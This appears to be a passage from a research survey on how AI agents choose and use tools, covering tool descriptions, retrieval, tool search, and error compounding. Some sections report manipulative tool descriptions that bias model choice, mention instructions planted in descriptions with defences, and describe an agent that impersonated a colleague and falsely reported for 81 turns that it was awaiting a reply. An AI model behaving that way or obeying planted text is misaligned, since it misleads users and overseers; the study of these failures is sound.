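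The description of the stock-price tool suggests why less text worked better in finance. Its new guidelines included the useful fact that the end date should be one day later than expected, because the tool returns prices only up to the previous day. But its new limitations included the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1 mini had apparently detected a conflict in its source material and left it unresolved for the next model.

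These comparisons are small. The finance area has 40 tasks, so the ten-point difference comes from four of them. The researchers report that leaving out the examples made no significant difference, which agrees with Anthropic's advice to give examples a low priority. But success fell in three of the five combinations, and tests of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

Lu and colleagues measured their average change of 6.34 percentage points by altering one field at a time in the documentation of 26 office tools, which handle jobs such as email, calendars and data analysis. They removed the field if the documentation contained it and added it if not. Adding the conditions under which a call is allowed helped GPT-4o in all three areas that the paper shows, by 0.75 to 11.25 points, although few datasets include this field. The effect of removing the marks for optional inputs varied by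 model. It lowered the success of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points.

Twelve of the 17 fields helped at least one of the three models and harmed at least one other. Lu and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of fields suits every agent, but the count is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If no field had any real effect and each result went up or down at random, all three models would move in the same direction a quarter of the time and disagree on about 13 of the 17 fields, which is almost exactly what was observed. Lu and colleagues repeated their later experiments 15 times per setting but mention no repeats for this one. The larger individual effects may well be real. The safest conclusion is that a developer can't assume a field that helped one model will help another, and has to test it.

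### Shortening descriptions

Longer descriptions take up context and cost money, so some researchers have tried shortening them. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *EASYTOOL*, began with web APIs whose documentation was full of addresses, identifiers and other details that a model doesn't need. In their method, EasyTool, ChatGPT first reduces the documentation to a short statement of what the tool and its functions do. It then writes a scenario with sample inputs for each function, and the researchers run the function with these inputs to check that they work. For eBay's product lookup, the scenario is a user who wants the details of product 1954 in Germany, with both values filled in.

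This reduced the average documentation in ToolBench, a large collection of public web APIs, from 2,530 tokens to 748. In RestBench, a smaller collection, it went from 3,881 to 103. The researchers then tried the new text on 300 of the hardest ToolBench requests, which needed about seven tools each. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was satisfactory. All the models in this table could abandon a failed sequence of calls and try another:

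| Model | Success with original text | Success with EasyTool |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 70.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 0.0% | 47.0% |

Length was probably part of the problem, since full documentation for seven tools would come to nearly 18,000 tokens, more than many models of the time could accept. But EasyTool also added worked examples, so the gains don't show that shortening alone helps. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. On ToolBench's own measure, which uses ChatGPT to decide whether a request was completed, ChatGPT as the agent improved only from 62.3% to 69.8%.

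EasyTool also works less well with newer models. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it with GPT-4.1 on StableToolBench, a more stable version of ToolBench, where it did worse than the original descriptions. They attribute this to Yuan and colleagues having tuned its instructions for older models. On RestBench, however, EasyTool still beat the originals, by three points on tasks with a film database and eight on tasks with Spotify. A newer model can hold much more text, so it gains less from compression and may lose details it could have used.

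Longer descriptions still use more tokens with newer models, though the increase can be modest. In the main experiment by Lu and colleagues, the documentation averaged 153 tokens per tool before they improved it and 189 afterwards. At that rate, improving the documentation for 26 tools would add about 950 tokens to every request. Some tools need far more tokens. Hasan and colleagues had to leave out the examples for browser tools because they were too long for the models' contexts.

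### Revising a description after trying the tool

A rewriter that sees only the old description can make it clearer, but it can't discover an undocumented rule. Several methods therefore have a model try the tool first. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes one called DRAFT, in which a model makes trial calls, compares the results with the documentation and suggests corrections. It then rewrites the documentation and proposes what to try next. It repeats these steps for each tool until further changes to that tool's documentation would be redundant. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes a related method, Play2Prompt, in which a model practises with a tool and then reflects on the results.

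Lu and colleagues object that trial calls show how a tool behaves by itself, whereas many failures occur only in the course of a complete task. A model might understand both `search_trains` and `hold_seat`, for example, and still hold a seat before the user has chosen a train. Their own method, DocsChisel, begins with failed trajectories:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with the original documentation, and the software records each failure.
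2. A second model compares each failed trajectory with the correct solution and decides which fields of the documentation may be responsible.
3. It plans changes to those fields, which it can add, remove or reword, and writes a new version.
4. The agent tries the tasks again, including those it had solved before, in case the new text has made them worse.
5. The software keeps the new version as a candidate if it does at least as well as the original on a separate set of tasks.

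After five rounds, the software chooses the best candidate for each tool, or the shortest if several are equally good. The second model also records which changes have helped other tools in the same area.

The method raised success by an average of 95.89% over the original documentation on tasks it had not used. This gain is relative, so an increase from 10% to 19.6% and one from 45% to 88% would both count as about 96%. The absolute scores that Lu and colleagues give for data analysis are more informative. An agent running on GPT-4o succeeded on 56.25% of tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 had revised the documentation, but on only 21.25% when GPT-4o had revised it, a difference of 35 percentage points.

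In the same experiment, the agent with the best documentation called exactly the right tools in 93.75% of tasks, but in at least 37.5% of tasks it did so and still failed. Lu and colleagues mention causes that documentation can't remove, such as a bad division of the task into steps, random variation in the model's reasoning, and requests that lack necessary information.

DocsChisel took 12.65 minutes per tool, compared with 2.26 minutes for DRAFT and 14 seconds for EasyTool. It also needs a set of tasks with known solutions, which most developers of a new tool won't have.

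This effort may not always be necessary. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that in a working commercial system, one rewrite by a language model achieved most of the possible improvement. The model was given examples of requests that the system had wrongly sent to a skill (one of its separate capabilities) or wrongly kept from it. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that five rounds gave 80% more success than one, again in relative terms. The two results concern different problems. A single rewrite can clarify which requests a tool should handle, but an agent working through a complete task may run into one undocumented rule only after getting past another.

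Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends a similar process for developers who revise descriptions themselves. It suggests describing a tool as if to a new colleague, including what an experienced colleague would take for granted, such as special query formats, unusual terms and how the underlying data fit together. Input names should be specific, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. The developer then runs realistic tasks and reads the transcripts, or gives them to Claude to analyse. Many calls with invalid inputs, for example, may point to an unclear description.

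Anthropic reports that Claude's improved versions of its Slack and Asana tools did better than the versions its staff had written. It compared them on tasks that hadn't been used to make the improvements, to check that the gains carried over. Anthropic also credits precise changes to tool descriptions for Claude Sonnet 3.5's record score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but doesn't say how much they contributed.

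### Training a model to write descriptions

Repeating this process for every new tool is slow, and some tools are unsafe to try out. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to improve descriptions without calling the tools. They illustrate the aim with `publication_year.find`, a tool that "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, a model entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the description specified the "full title", the model entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Newton published the law.

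To produce training material, Guo and colleagues had an agent attempt 2,189 invented requests with 991 real tools. A language model improved each tool's description, first by following general guidelines and then by adding rules learned from the agent's failures. The small model learned to reproduce the final version. Early in training, it usually saw a summary of the agent's attempts along with the original description. Later, it increasingly had to work without the summary, as it would with a new tool. The researchers call the result Trace-Free+.

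They tested it on tools that weren't in the training material, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The middle column shows descriptions that a model had improved by following the general guidelines alone:

| Requests completed | Original | General guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
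| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

Better descriptions helped only a little with one-step requests and much more with longer ones. One reason is that a request counts as completed only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step request succeeds 51% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 90% raises that to 73%. In most cases, general guidelines gave a large part of the benefit without any training.

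These tests didn't let mistakes accumulate, however, because the software ran the correct tool at each step, whatever the agent chose, and passed its result to the next step. This helps show whether the agent understood each description, but not how it would cope with its own mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers ran whichever tool the agent had chosen and added as many as 150 irrelevant or similar tools. The agent completed about 61% more requests, in relative terms, with Trace-Free+ than with the original descriptions. The gains were small on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where strong models already did well, and Gemini 3 Pro improved by at most 1.4 points.

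Trace-Free+ can also add rules that nobody has checked. The original description of a tool that rates walkability was just "Get Walk Score", and the text for one of its inputs came from an unrelated film database. Trace-Free+ added that latitude must be between -90 and 90, which is true of any latitude, and that two other inputs accept only the text "1". Guo and colleagues consider these additions correct, but warn that the model may invent limits for unfamiliar tools. They have not measured how often it does so. An invented limit could stop an agent from making a valid call, and the agent would get no error message because it never made the call.

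### Whether the wording or the model was at fault

Hasan and colleagues blame the stock-price tool's specification for the broad requests, which they say were "not a model bug". This seems plausible, because the failure disappeared when the description changed and the model stayed the same.

If changing only a tool's description removes a failure, then the old description contributed to it. The model may have contributed too, because a failure can depend on both. So the fix doesn't prove that the old description was badly written, just as a larger road sign that helps a short-sighted driver doesn't prove that the original sign was badly made.

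Guo and colleagues improved a Qwen3-4B agent in two ways, by rewriting the tool descriptions and by training the agent. On StableToolBench, the agent completed 37.4% of requests at first, 40.1% with new descriptions, and 40.0% with training and the old descriptions. Doing both gave 41.8%, a smaller gain than the two separate gains added together. The differences are small, but they suggest that either method could fix some of the same failures. If so, a successful rewrite doesn't prove that the description alone was at fault, because training the model might have fixed the same failure.

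A case from Anthropic points more clearly to the model as the source of the error. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search, Claude needlessly added "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic stopped this by improving the tool's description. Nothing in the account suggests that the old description called for a year, so the new wording seems to have corrected a habit of the model's, and a model without that habit might not have needed it.

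A better test is whether a competent reader who had only the same text could have worked out the right call. Nobody could guess that the stock-price tool leaves out the end date itself, so a description without that fact is defective for every reader. The Newton's law case is less clear. The input was called `work_title`, and a librarian would probably have realised that the name of a law isn't the title of a book. The model also knew the title, since it supplied it as soon as the description asked for the full title. Either a clearer description or a more careful reading could have prevented the error.

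A developer who only wants the tool to work may not need to know at first whether a sentence supplies a missing fact or corrects a model's habit, because the developer of an MCP server can edit a description in minutes but can't retrain the models that read it. The difference matters more when the model changes. A fact about the end date will remain useful to any new model, but an instruction to leave the year out of searches may become unnecessary, or may stop a model from adding a year when the user wants one. It therefore helps to record why each sentence is in a description, and to retest the ones that correct a model's habits when a new model arrives.

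## Choosing one tool among many

Each of the four train tools does something different, so a clear description of each is nearly enough for the model to choose correctly. A client that connects to several servers may offer hundreds of tools, so each description has to distinguish its tool from all the others.

If the client sends the full list of tools, the probability of each tool's name depends on the request, the earlier results and all the descriptions together. A change elsewhere in the list can therefore make a description inadequate. Suppose the client adds a second rail company's tool, `find_journeys`, with the description "Find rail journeys in Europe". The description of `search_trains` is still accurate, but it is no longer enough to determine which of the two tools the model should call for a trip from Lyon to Turin.

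### How much accuracy falls in longer lists

*HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models on 500 requests with 10, 50 and 100 tools to choose from. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool for 98.4% of requests with 10 tools and 88.2% with 100, and the other two models' accuracy fell by about as much. These losses compound in tasks with several steps.

A long list of tools can also stop a model from calling any of them. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests that led to no call rose from 8% to 19% as tool specifications filled more of the context. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose one and write its arguments.

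The effect of adding tools also depends on the model. *TimeART* (2026) compared two models on questions about time series, such as sales figures over several years. As the list grew from 5 tools to 21, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell from 43.48% to 40.31%. A model trained to use these tools improved from 48.50% to 57.05%, presumably because it knew what the added tools did and could make use of them.

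Overlap between tools may matter more than their number. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) introduces a customer-service test with 128 tools for a shop and a telecoms company, many of them deliberately made easy to confuse. After each choice, the software continued with the correct call, so one mistake couldn't cause the next. GPT-5.4 chose the right tool in 57.2% of steps. This figure somewhat understates its accuracy, because the scoring usually accepted only one order of calls even when another would have worked.

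In many of the mistakes, the model chose a general tool over a narrow one. The shop had a general tool, `get_order_details`, and narrow ones such as `add_gift_message` and `split_order_shipment`. In the 315 steps where one of five narrow tools was correct, GPT-5.4 called the general tool instead 36.4% of the time. It chose `split_order_shipment` correctly only 14% of the time. The general tool's description covers part of almost any request about an order, so it is a plausible choice even when a better one is available.

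*Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions.

### Tools from different makers

A single developer can avoid such overlaps by designing the tools together. With MCP, a user can combine servers from developers who worked independently. This may lead to what Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* calls "tool-space interference", where tools that work well separately make the agent slower, more expensive or less successful when it has them all at once.

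Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, its own system of cooperating agents, which can already browse the web and use a command line. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives it a third way to work on a code repository, so it has to choose among the three at every step that involves GitHub. The three don't share all of their state. Switching branches in the browser leaves the command line on the old branch, and logging in through the MCP server doesn't log the browser in. The agents can therefore misjudge the current state even when each tool behaves correctly.

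Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries to see how common the conditions for interference are. Most servers had four tools or fewer, though the largest had 256. It found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including a `search` tool on 32 servers. OpenAI's kit for building agents reports an error when two names clash, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a prefix to each name. A prefix lets the client send the call to the right server, but the model still has to decide which `search` the user needs. Models can also confuse tools whose names are unique but similar, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists choosing the wrong tool among the most common failures, especially with pairs like this.

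Tool definitions also take up limited space in the context window. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens before the user has written anything. Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000 of these, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions use.

Tool results can be far longer than tool definitions, and MCP sets no limit on their length. In Microsoft's tests, half of the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one returned 557,766. Sixteen tools could overflow GPT-4o's 128,000-token context in a single call, so one server's tool can use up the context that another server's tools need. Microsoft suggests that clients summarise long results or split them into pages.

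The developer of a server can do little about this, because an MCP server presents the same tools to every client. Microsoft wants MCP to add formal namespaces (named groups of tools), which would prevent name clashes and let a model choose a group before choosing a tool.

### Retrieving the most relevant tools

A client can also load only the tools that seem relevant to the request. The usual method, tool retrieval, borrows from search engines:

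1. Before any request arrives, an embedding model converts the name and description of each tool into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. When a request arrives, the same model converts it into a vector.
3. The software compares the request's vector with each tool's vector.
4. It ranks the tools by similarity and loads the best few, often five or ten, into the context.
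5. The model chooses from these tools as usual.

The comparison normally uses cosine similarity. For a request with vector r and a tool with vector d, the similarity is `(r_1 d_1 + … + r_n d_n) / (|r| |d|)`, where |r| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Many systems combine this with BM25, an older formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight.

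The weakness of this method shows up when a task takes several steps. Suppose the train tools belong to a large catalogue and the user writes, "Buy me the cheapest ticket from Lyon to Turin." With invented scores, the ranking might be:

| Rank | Tool | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_trains` | 0.61 |
| 2 | `search_buses` | 0.58 |
| 3 | `buy_museum_ticket` | 0.49 |
| 4 | `pay` | 0.47 |
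| 5 | `compare_fares` | 0.45 |
| 6 | `hold_seat` | 0.33 |

A client that loads five tools leaves out `hold_seat` because the user didn't mention holding a seat, but includes the museum tool because it sells tickets. The model can then find a train but can't pay for it, since `pay` requires the `hold_id` that `hold_seat` returns. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) argues that retrieval should look for a set of tools that work together instead of scoring each tool separately.

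Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, show how the usual measure of retrieval hides this failure. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and edit an entry in Linear, a program for tracking work. If the top ten tools include the one for editing but not the one for finding, recall, the share of needed tools that were retrieved, is 50%, but the agent can't do the task. Under completeness, the share of requests for which every needed tool was retrieved, this request counts as a failure. Of 1,181 tools that the researchers' company, Arcade, had optimised for agents, 504 had a similar dependency: they needed an identifier that only an earlier call could supply.

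Partee and colleagues tested Arcade's retrieval system on ToolRet, a public benchmark with about 8,000 requests and 44,000 tools. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), the benchmark's paper, points out that most earlier research avoided the retrieval problem by hand-picking 10 to 20 relevant tools for each task.

| Top ten results on ToolRet | BM25 | Arcade's system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 37.0% | 55.2% |
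| Completeness | 28.8% | 45.2% |

Even the better system left out at least one needed tool for more than half of the requests, although the average request needed fewer than two. These scores don't show how many of the missing tools were for intermediate steps. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of missing tool: one that the user asked for, one that another retrieved tool depends on, and one that ranked just below the cutoff. Loading a few more tools would reliably fix only the last kind.

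### Searching again at each step

One remedy, used in *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2025), is to split a request into smaller tasks and retrieve tools for each one instead of once for the whole request. The method also ranks servers and tools in one list, replaces each tool with the server it belongs to, and keeps the first few distinct servers. A search that finds `pay` would therefore return the whole train service, including `hold_seat`.

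On a benchmark with 70 servers and 527 tools, the five top-ranked servers included 83% of the servers needed, compared with 70% to 74% for two earlier systems. The test covered only the search for servers, so it doesn't show whether an agent would then have called the right tools.

Kher and colleagues use records of earlier successful runs. Their program, TRACER, arranges the recorded calls in a tree, in which each branch leads to a tool that came next in some earlier run. At each step it finds the point in the tree that matches the agent's calls so far, and the branches from that point give the candidates. It then scores each one:

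`score = ((1 − w) × L + w × P) / T`

P is the logarithm of how often the tool came next. L is the logarithm of a measure of similarity between the current conversation and the earlier ones in which the tool came next. A small trained formula sets the weight w, between 0 and 1, and the scale T. On the main test, w averaged 0.019, so the ranking within the tree depended almost entirely on the similarity between conversations.

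With TRACER's best five tools instead of all 128, GPT-5.4 chose the correct tool in 61.9% of steps, up from 57.2%, and the prompt shrank from 14,200 tokens to 2,800. The model mistakenly called `get_order_details` in 16.4% of the relevant steps, down from 36.4%.

But a short list helps only if it contains the right tool. On a smaller version of the test with 46 tools, Grok-4 chose correctly in 62.4% of steps with the full list and 70.8% with ten tools from TRACER. When a retriever picked ten tools by their similarity to the conversation, Grok-4 chose correctly in only 35.8% of steps. The retriever's omissions reduced accuracy far more than the long list did.

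The benefit largely disappeared when GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own calls, including its mistakes. It completed 58.2% of tasks with the full list and 58.3% with TRACER, but needed to see 23% of the tools to reach the TRACER figure. At eight of the 12 settings, it did worse with TRACER than with the full list. One wrong call could lead to a sequence that no earlier run contained, and TRACER then ranked tools by description instead. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini gained up to 15.2 points. A new tool has no history, so this method can't replace good descriptions.

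### Letting the model search

In tool search, the model decides when to look for a tool and what to look for. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes the steps:

1. The developer sends every definition to Anthropic but marks most of the tools as deferred, which keeps them out of the context.
2. The context starts with a search tool and any tools that the developer has not deferred.
3. When the model needs something else, it writes a search, either in ordinary words or as a pattern of characters.
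4. Anthropic's software compares the search with the names and descriptions of the tools and their inputs, and returns up to five matches by default.
5. It adds the full definitions of these tools to the conversation, and the model can call them from then on.

The model can search again whenever it needs another tool. If it has found `pay`, it can learn the name of the missing tool from the input's description, "A hold_id from hold_seat". Descriptions that name the source of an identifier are therefore even more useful in a searchable catalogue than in a short list.

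A model can only search for tools well if it has some idea of which tools exist. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model sees the names and descriptions of all tool groups from the start and searches for the details. With Anthropic's version, the model can't see deferred tools until a search finds them, so Anthropic recommends listing the main categories in the system prompt.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% on internal tests with large tool libraries, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. It did not describe the tests or say how many tools they used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports that tool search reduced total token use by 47% on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers and left accuracy unchanged. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results would fit a trend of newer models losing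 less accuracy when given a long list of tools, in which case search would mainly save money.

Partee and colleagues studied how an agent's tool searches go wrong. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked on business tasks that involved programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. It sent Arcade's system descriptions of what it needed and received five tools for each. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93%. That is much higher than the 45.2% on ToolRet, but Codex was searching only 100 tools.

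The searches missed 24 required tools in the remaining sessions. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these misses to the ranking. Ten others appeared later, when the agent searched for a part of the task it had first left out, and no search returned the other 13. The researchers conclude that most misses came from how the agent divided up the task. Tool search thus moves part of the problem from the retriever to the model, which must recognise that it needs a tool before it can look for one.

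### Descriptions written to win

A model that chooses a tool by comparing descriptions can be swayed by descriptions that praise the tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of this effect in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that needed one tool, and added a second tool that was identical except for a number in its name and an edited description. An unbiased model should have used the two tools about equally.

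The order of the tools alone made a large difference. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, though it could call both. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. The researchers therefore ran every test in both orders.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited and original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited and original |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective, to "be called whenever possible" | 78.3% and 10.5% | 66.9% and 8.5% |
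| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% and 18.6% | 47.7% and 27.1% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55.2% and 42.2% | 39.0% and 36.8% |
| Usage example | 47.3% and 41.9% | 46.7% and 29.3% |
| Several edits together | 75.6% and 6.2% | 69.6% and 6.2% |

Both models used a tool with the combined edits more than 11 times as often as an otherwise identical tool. The claim of effectiveness increased a tool's use in all ten models tested. The effect was largest in o4-mini, a reasoning model, which used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. Reasoning didn't prevent the effect, and Faghih and colleagues suspect that more of it may even strengthen such preferences.

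These results come from single calls, and most of the models were small. The tools were also identical, so the choice made no difference to the user, and a strong preference between equal tools doesn't prove that a model would pick a clearly worse one. In a real market, however, competing tools differ in price and quality in ways that their descriptions may not reveal, and developers can easily add a sentence of praise. Tool search gives them another incentive to tailor their descriptions. Anthropic advises developers to use keywords that match how users describe their tasks, which helps models find honestly described tools but could also bring an unsuitable one into the top five.

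Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording would help only partly, because the model still could not check a description against the tool's behaviour. They suggest giving it records of how each tool has performed for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. TRACER partly does this by using past runs, but only for one organisation's own tools.

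A malicious description can also carry instructions to the model, because it enters the same context as the user's request. The main defences limit which descriptions reach the model and what its calls can do:

- OpenAI tells developers whose programs load tools during a conversation to check the schemas and expose only trusted definitions.
- Arcade's system searches only an approved list, so a tool outside the list can't appear in the results however well its description matches.
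- The same system checks before every call that the user has given consent for the service and that the agent may use the tool. It also keeps passwords and other credentials out of the context.

These checks would hold even if a description had misled the model. They don't stop an approved tool from exaggerating its merits.

### Short lists and large catalogues

OpenAI recommends making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion". Anthropic says Claude's accuracy starts to fall at 30 to 50 tools, and suggests considering tool search with ten or more. Microsoft's *Tool search* gives a general reason to limit the number of tools, describing every tool as "both a capability and a distraction".

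The argument for a large catalogue is that a short list covers only the tasks its developer expected, and a model can't choose a tool that isn't listed, however accurately it chooses among the rest. Arcade offers about 8,200 tools, but its typical customer starts an agent with 30, less than 0.4% of them.

Partee and colleagues compared agents that had all 100 tools in their context with agents that had to search for them, using the same business tasks. Codex completed 273 of 327 tasks with the full list and 276 with search. Claude Code completed 76 of 81 with the full list and 74 with search. A list of 100 tools, far above both companies' thresholds, thus did not measurably hurt these agents' performance.

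The costs differed more. Search reduced Codex's input by 17% and Claude Code's by 40%, but lowered their bills by only 5.5% and 21.8%, and the saving for Codex could be due to chance. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, such as an unchanging list of tools. The Claude Code figures probably overstate the benefit of search, because that version of the system also kept long results out of the context. Arcade sells the system and ran the tests itself.

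Repeated searches can cancel the saving in input, because the model processes the conversation again after each search. Codex used 28% less input with search than with the full tool list when it searched once, but 32% more when it searched three times. For short tasks with 8 to 37 tools, search increased the input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list uses less input when there are fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

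The advice to keep few tools is sound for the tools a model sees at one time, but weaker for the total number it can reach. An agent with a narrow, stable job should have a short fixed list, so that it doesn't have to search for tools and risk missing one. An agent with varied work needs a searchable catalogue, and the evidence from TRACER suggests that its developer should worry more about leaving out a necessary tool than about including a few extra ones. Anthropic recommends always loading the three to five most frequently used tools, and OpenAI recommends groups of fewer than ten functions. It seems sensible to group tools that depend on each other and load them together, so that a search for `pay` also loads `hold_seat`.

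## Carrying information and state from one call to the next

Loading `hold_seat` together with `pay` gives the model both tools, but the hold may no longer exist by the time the model calls `pay`. During a task, the state of the world can differ from the record of it in the context, and either can differ from the assumption behind the model's next call or answer.

Suppose the model holds a seat on T517 at 14:00 and asks the user to approve the price, and the user replies at 14:20. The table shows this case and two others:

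| Situation | World state | Record in the context | What the model acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replies after 20 minutes | The hold has expired | H7302 holds a seat | The seat is still held |
| The model misreads the search result | T533 arrives at 16:00 | T533 arrives at 16:00 | T533 arrives before noon |
| A failed payment returns a success message | No ticket exists | The payment succeeded | The user has a ticket |

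In the second case the model only has to reread the context, but in the other two the context is out of date or wrong, so the model has to make a new call to find out what has happened.

Models are poor at judging when a result has become too old to use. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations about subjects that change at different speeds, from regulations to share prices, and varied the time before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from the earlier result. Each model's score was the average of how often it made a call when people wanted one and how often it refrained when they didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. The Qwen3 models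 mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. Newer models may do better, since all those tested date from 2025 or earlier and training on people's choices greatly raised the scores of several small ones.

A model can also act against evidence in its own context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

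In a study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the run failed in 72% of cases. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases. Claude annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

Rereading a record won't help if the record is false. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 false claims about assignments. When Claude had no way to check, it adopted a false claim from a tool result in 14 of 24 cases in one run and 7 of 24 in another run four days later. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, Claude used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. Claude was also invited to check in that run, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

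### How one call depends on another

In the train service, the input schemas show which calls need an identifier from an earlier one. A call can also depend on a setting that an earlier call changed, and the schema may not show this. *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) describes a server with two tools, `select_environment` and `tail_logs`. The first selects an environment, such as the live system or a test copy, and the second returns the latest lines of that environment's log. The call `tail_logs(100)` looks the same whichever environment is selected. If two calls select different environments, or the client repeats one of them after a timeout, the model may read the wrong log without any sign of a mistake.

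Madabhushi recommends making the environment an argument of `tail_logs` and adding a tool that lists the environments with their identifiers. This turns the hidden precondition into a data dependency that is explicit in the schema. It also lets reviewers see which system the call will access.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a task needs *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error makes the task fail. The probability of success is then `p^n`. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

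Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls below a chosen level *s*. The answer is `ln(s) / ln(p)`, rounded up. The last column below uses this formula with *s* at 50%:

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
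|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising the per-call success rate from 95% to 99% makes the feasible task about five times as long, although it is only a four-point gain on a test of single calls.

### Why steps are not independent

One error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

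They then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones to control how many were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a longer context itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not. Many current agents use such models, so the effect may matter less now than these results suggest.

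A mistake can spread even when the model copies nothing from its earlier answers, because a wrong call changes what the next call has to work with. *Capable but Unreliable* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs by the same model on the same task, and defined the usual path as the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. It reported that after one call off this path, the chance that the next call would also be off it was 22.7 points higher. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this, because the runs compared were of the same task, but some other difference between the runs could have caused both deviations.

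Dependence can also make the formula's estimate too low. If an agent never fails on half of its ten-step tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half, its average is 95% per step. The formula gives a completion rate of 60%, but the agent completes 67% of the tasks because its errors are concentrated in fewer of them.

The formula also assumes that no error is repaired. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption in a simple model where a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In an illustration with invented figures, each clean step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each contaminated step has a 5% chance of causing irreversible failure. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each contaminated step, about 60% do.

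A model may recover from few of its own errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of its trajectories on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and in 96% on τ²-bench, a customer-service test. It later recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the trajectories that had any.

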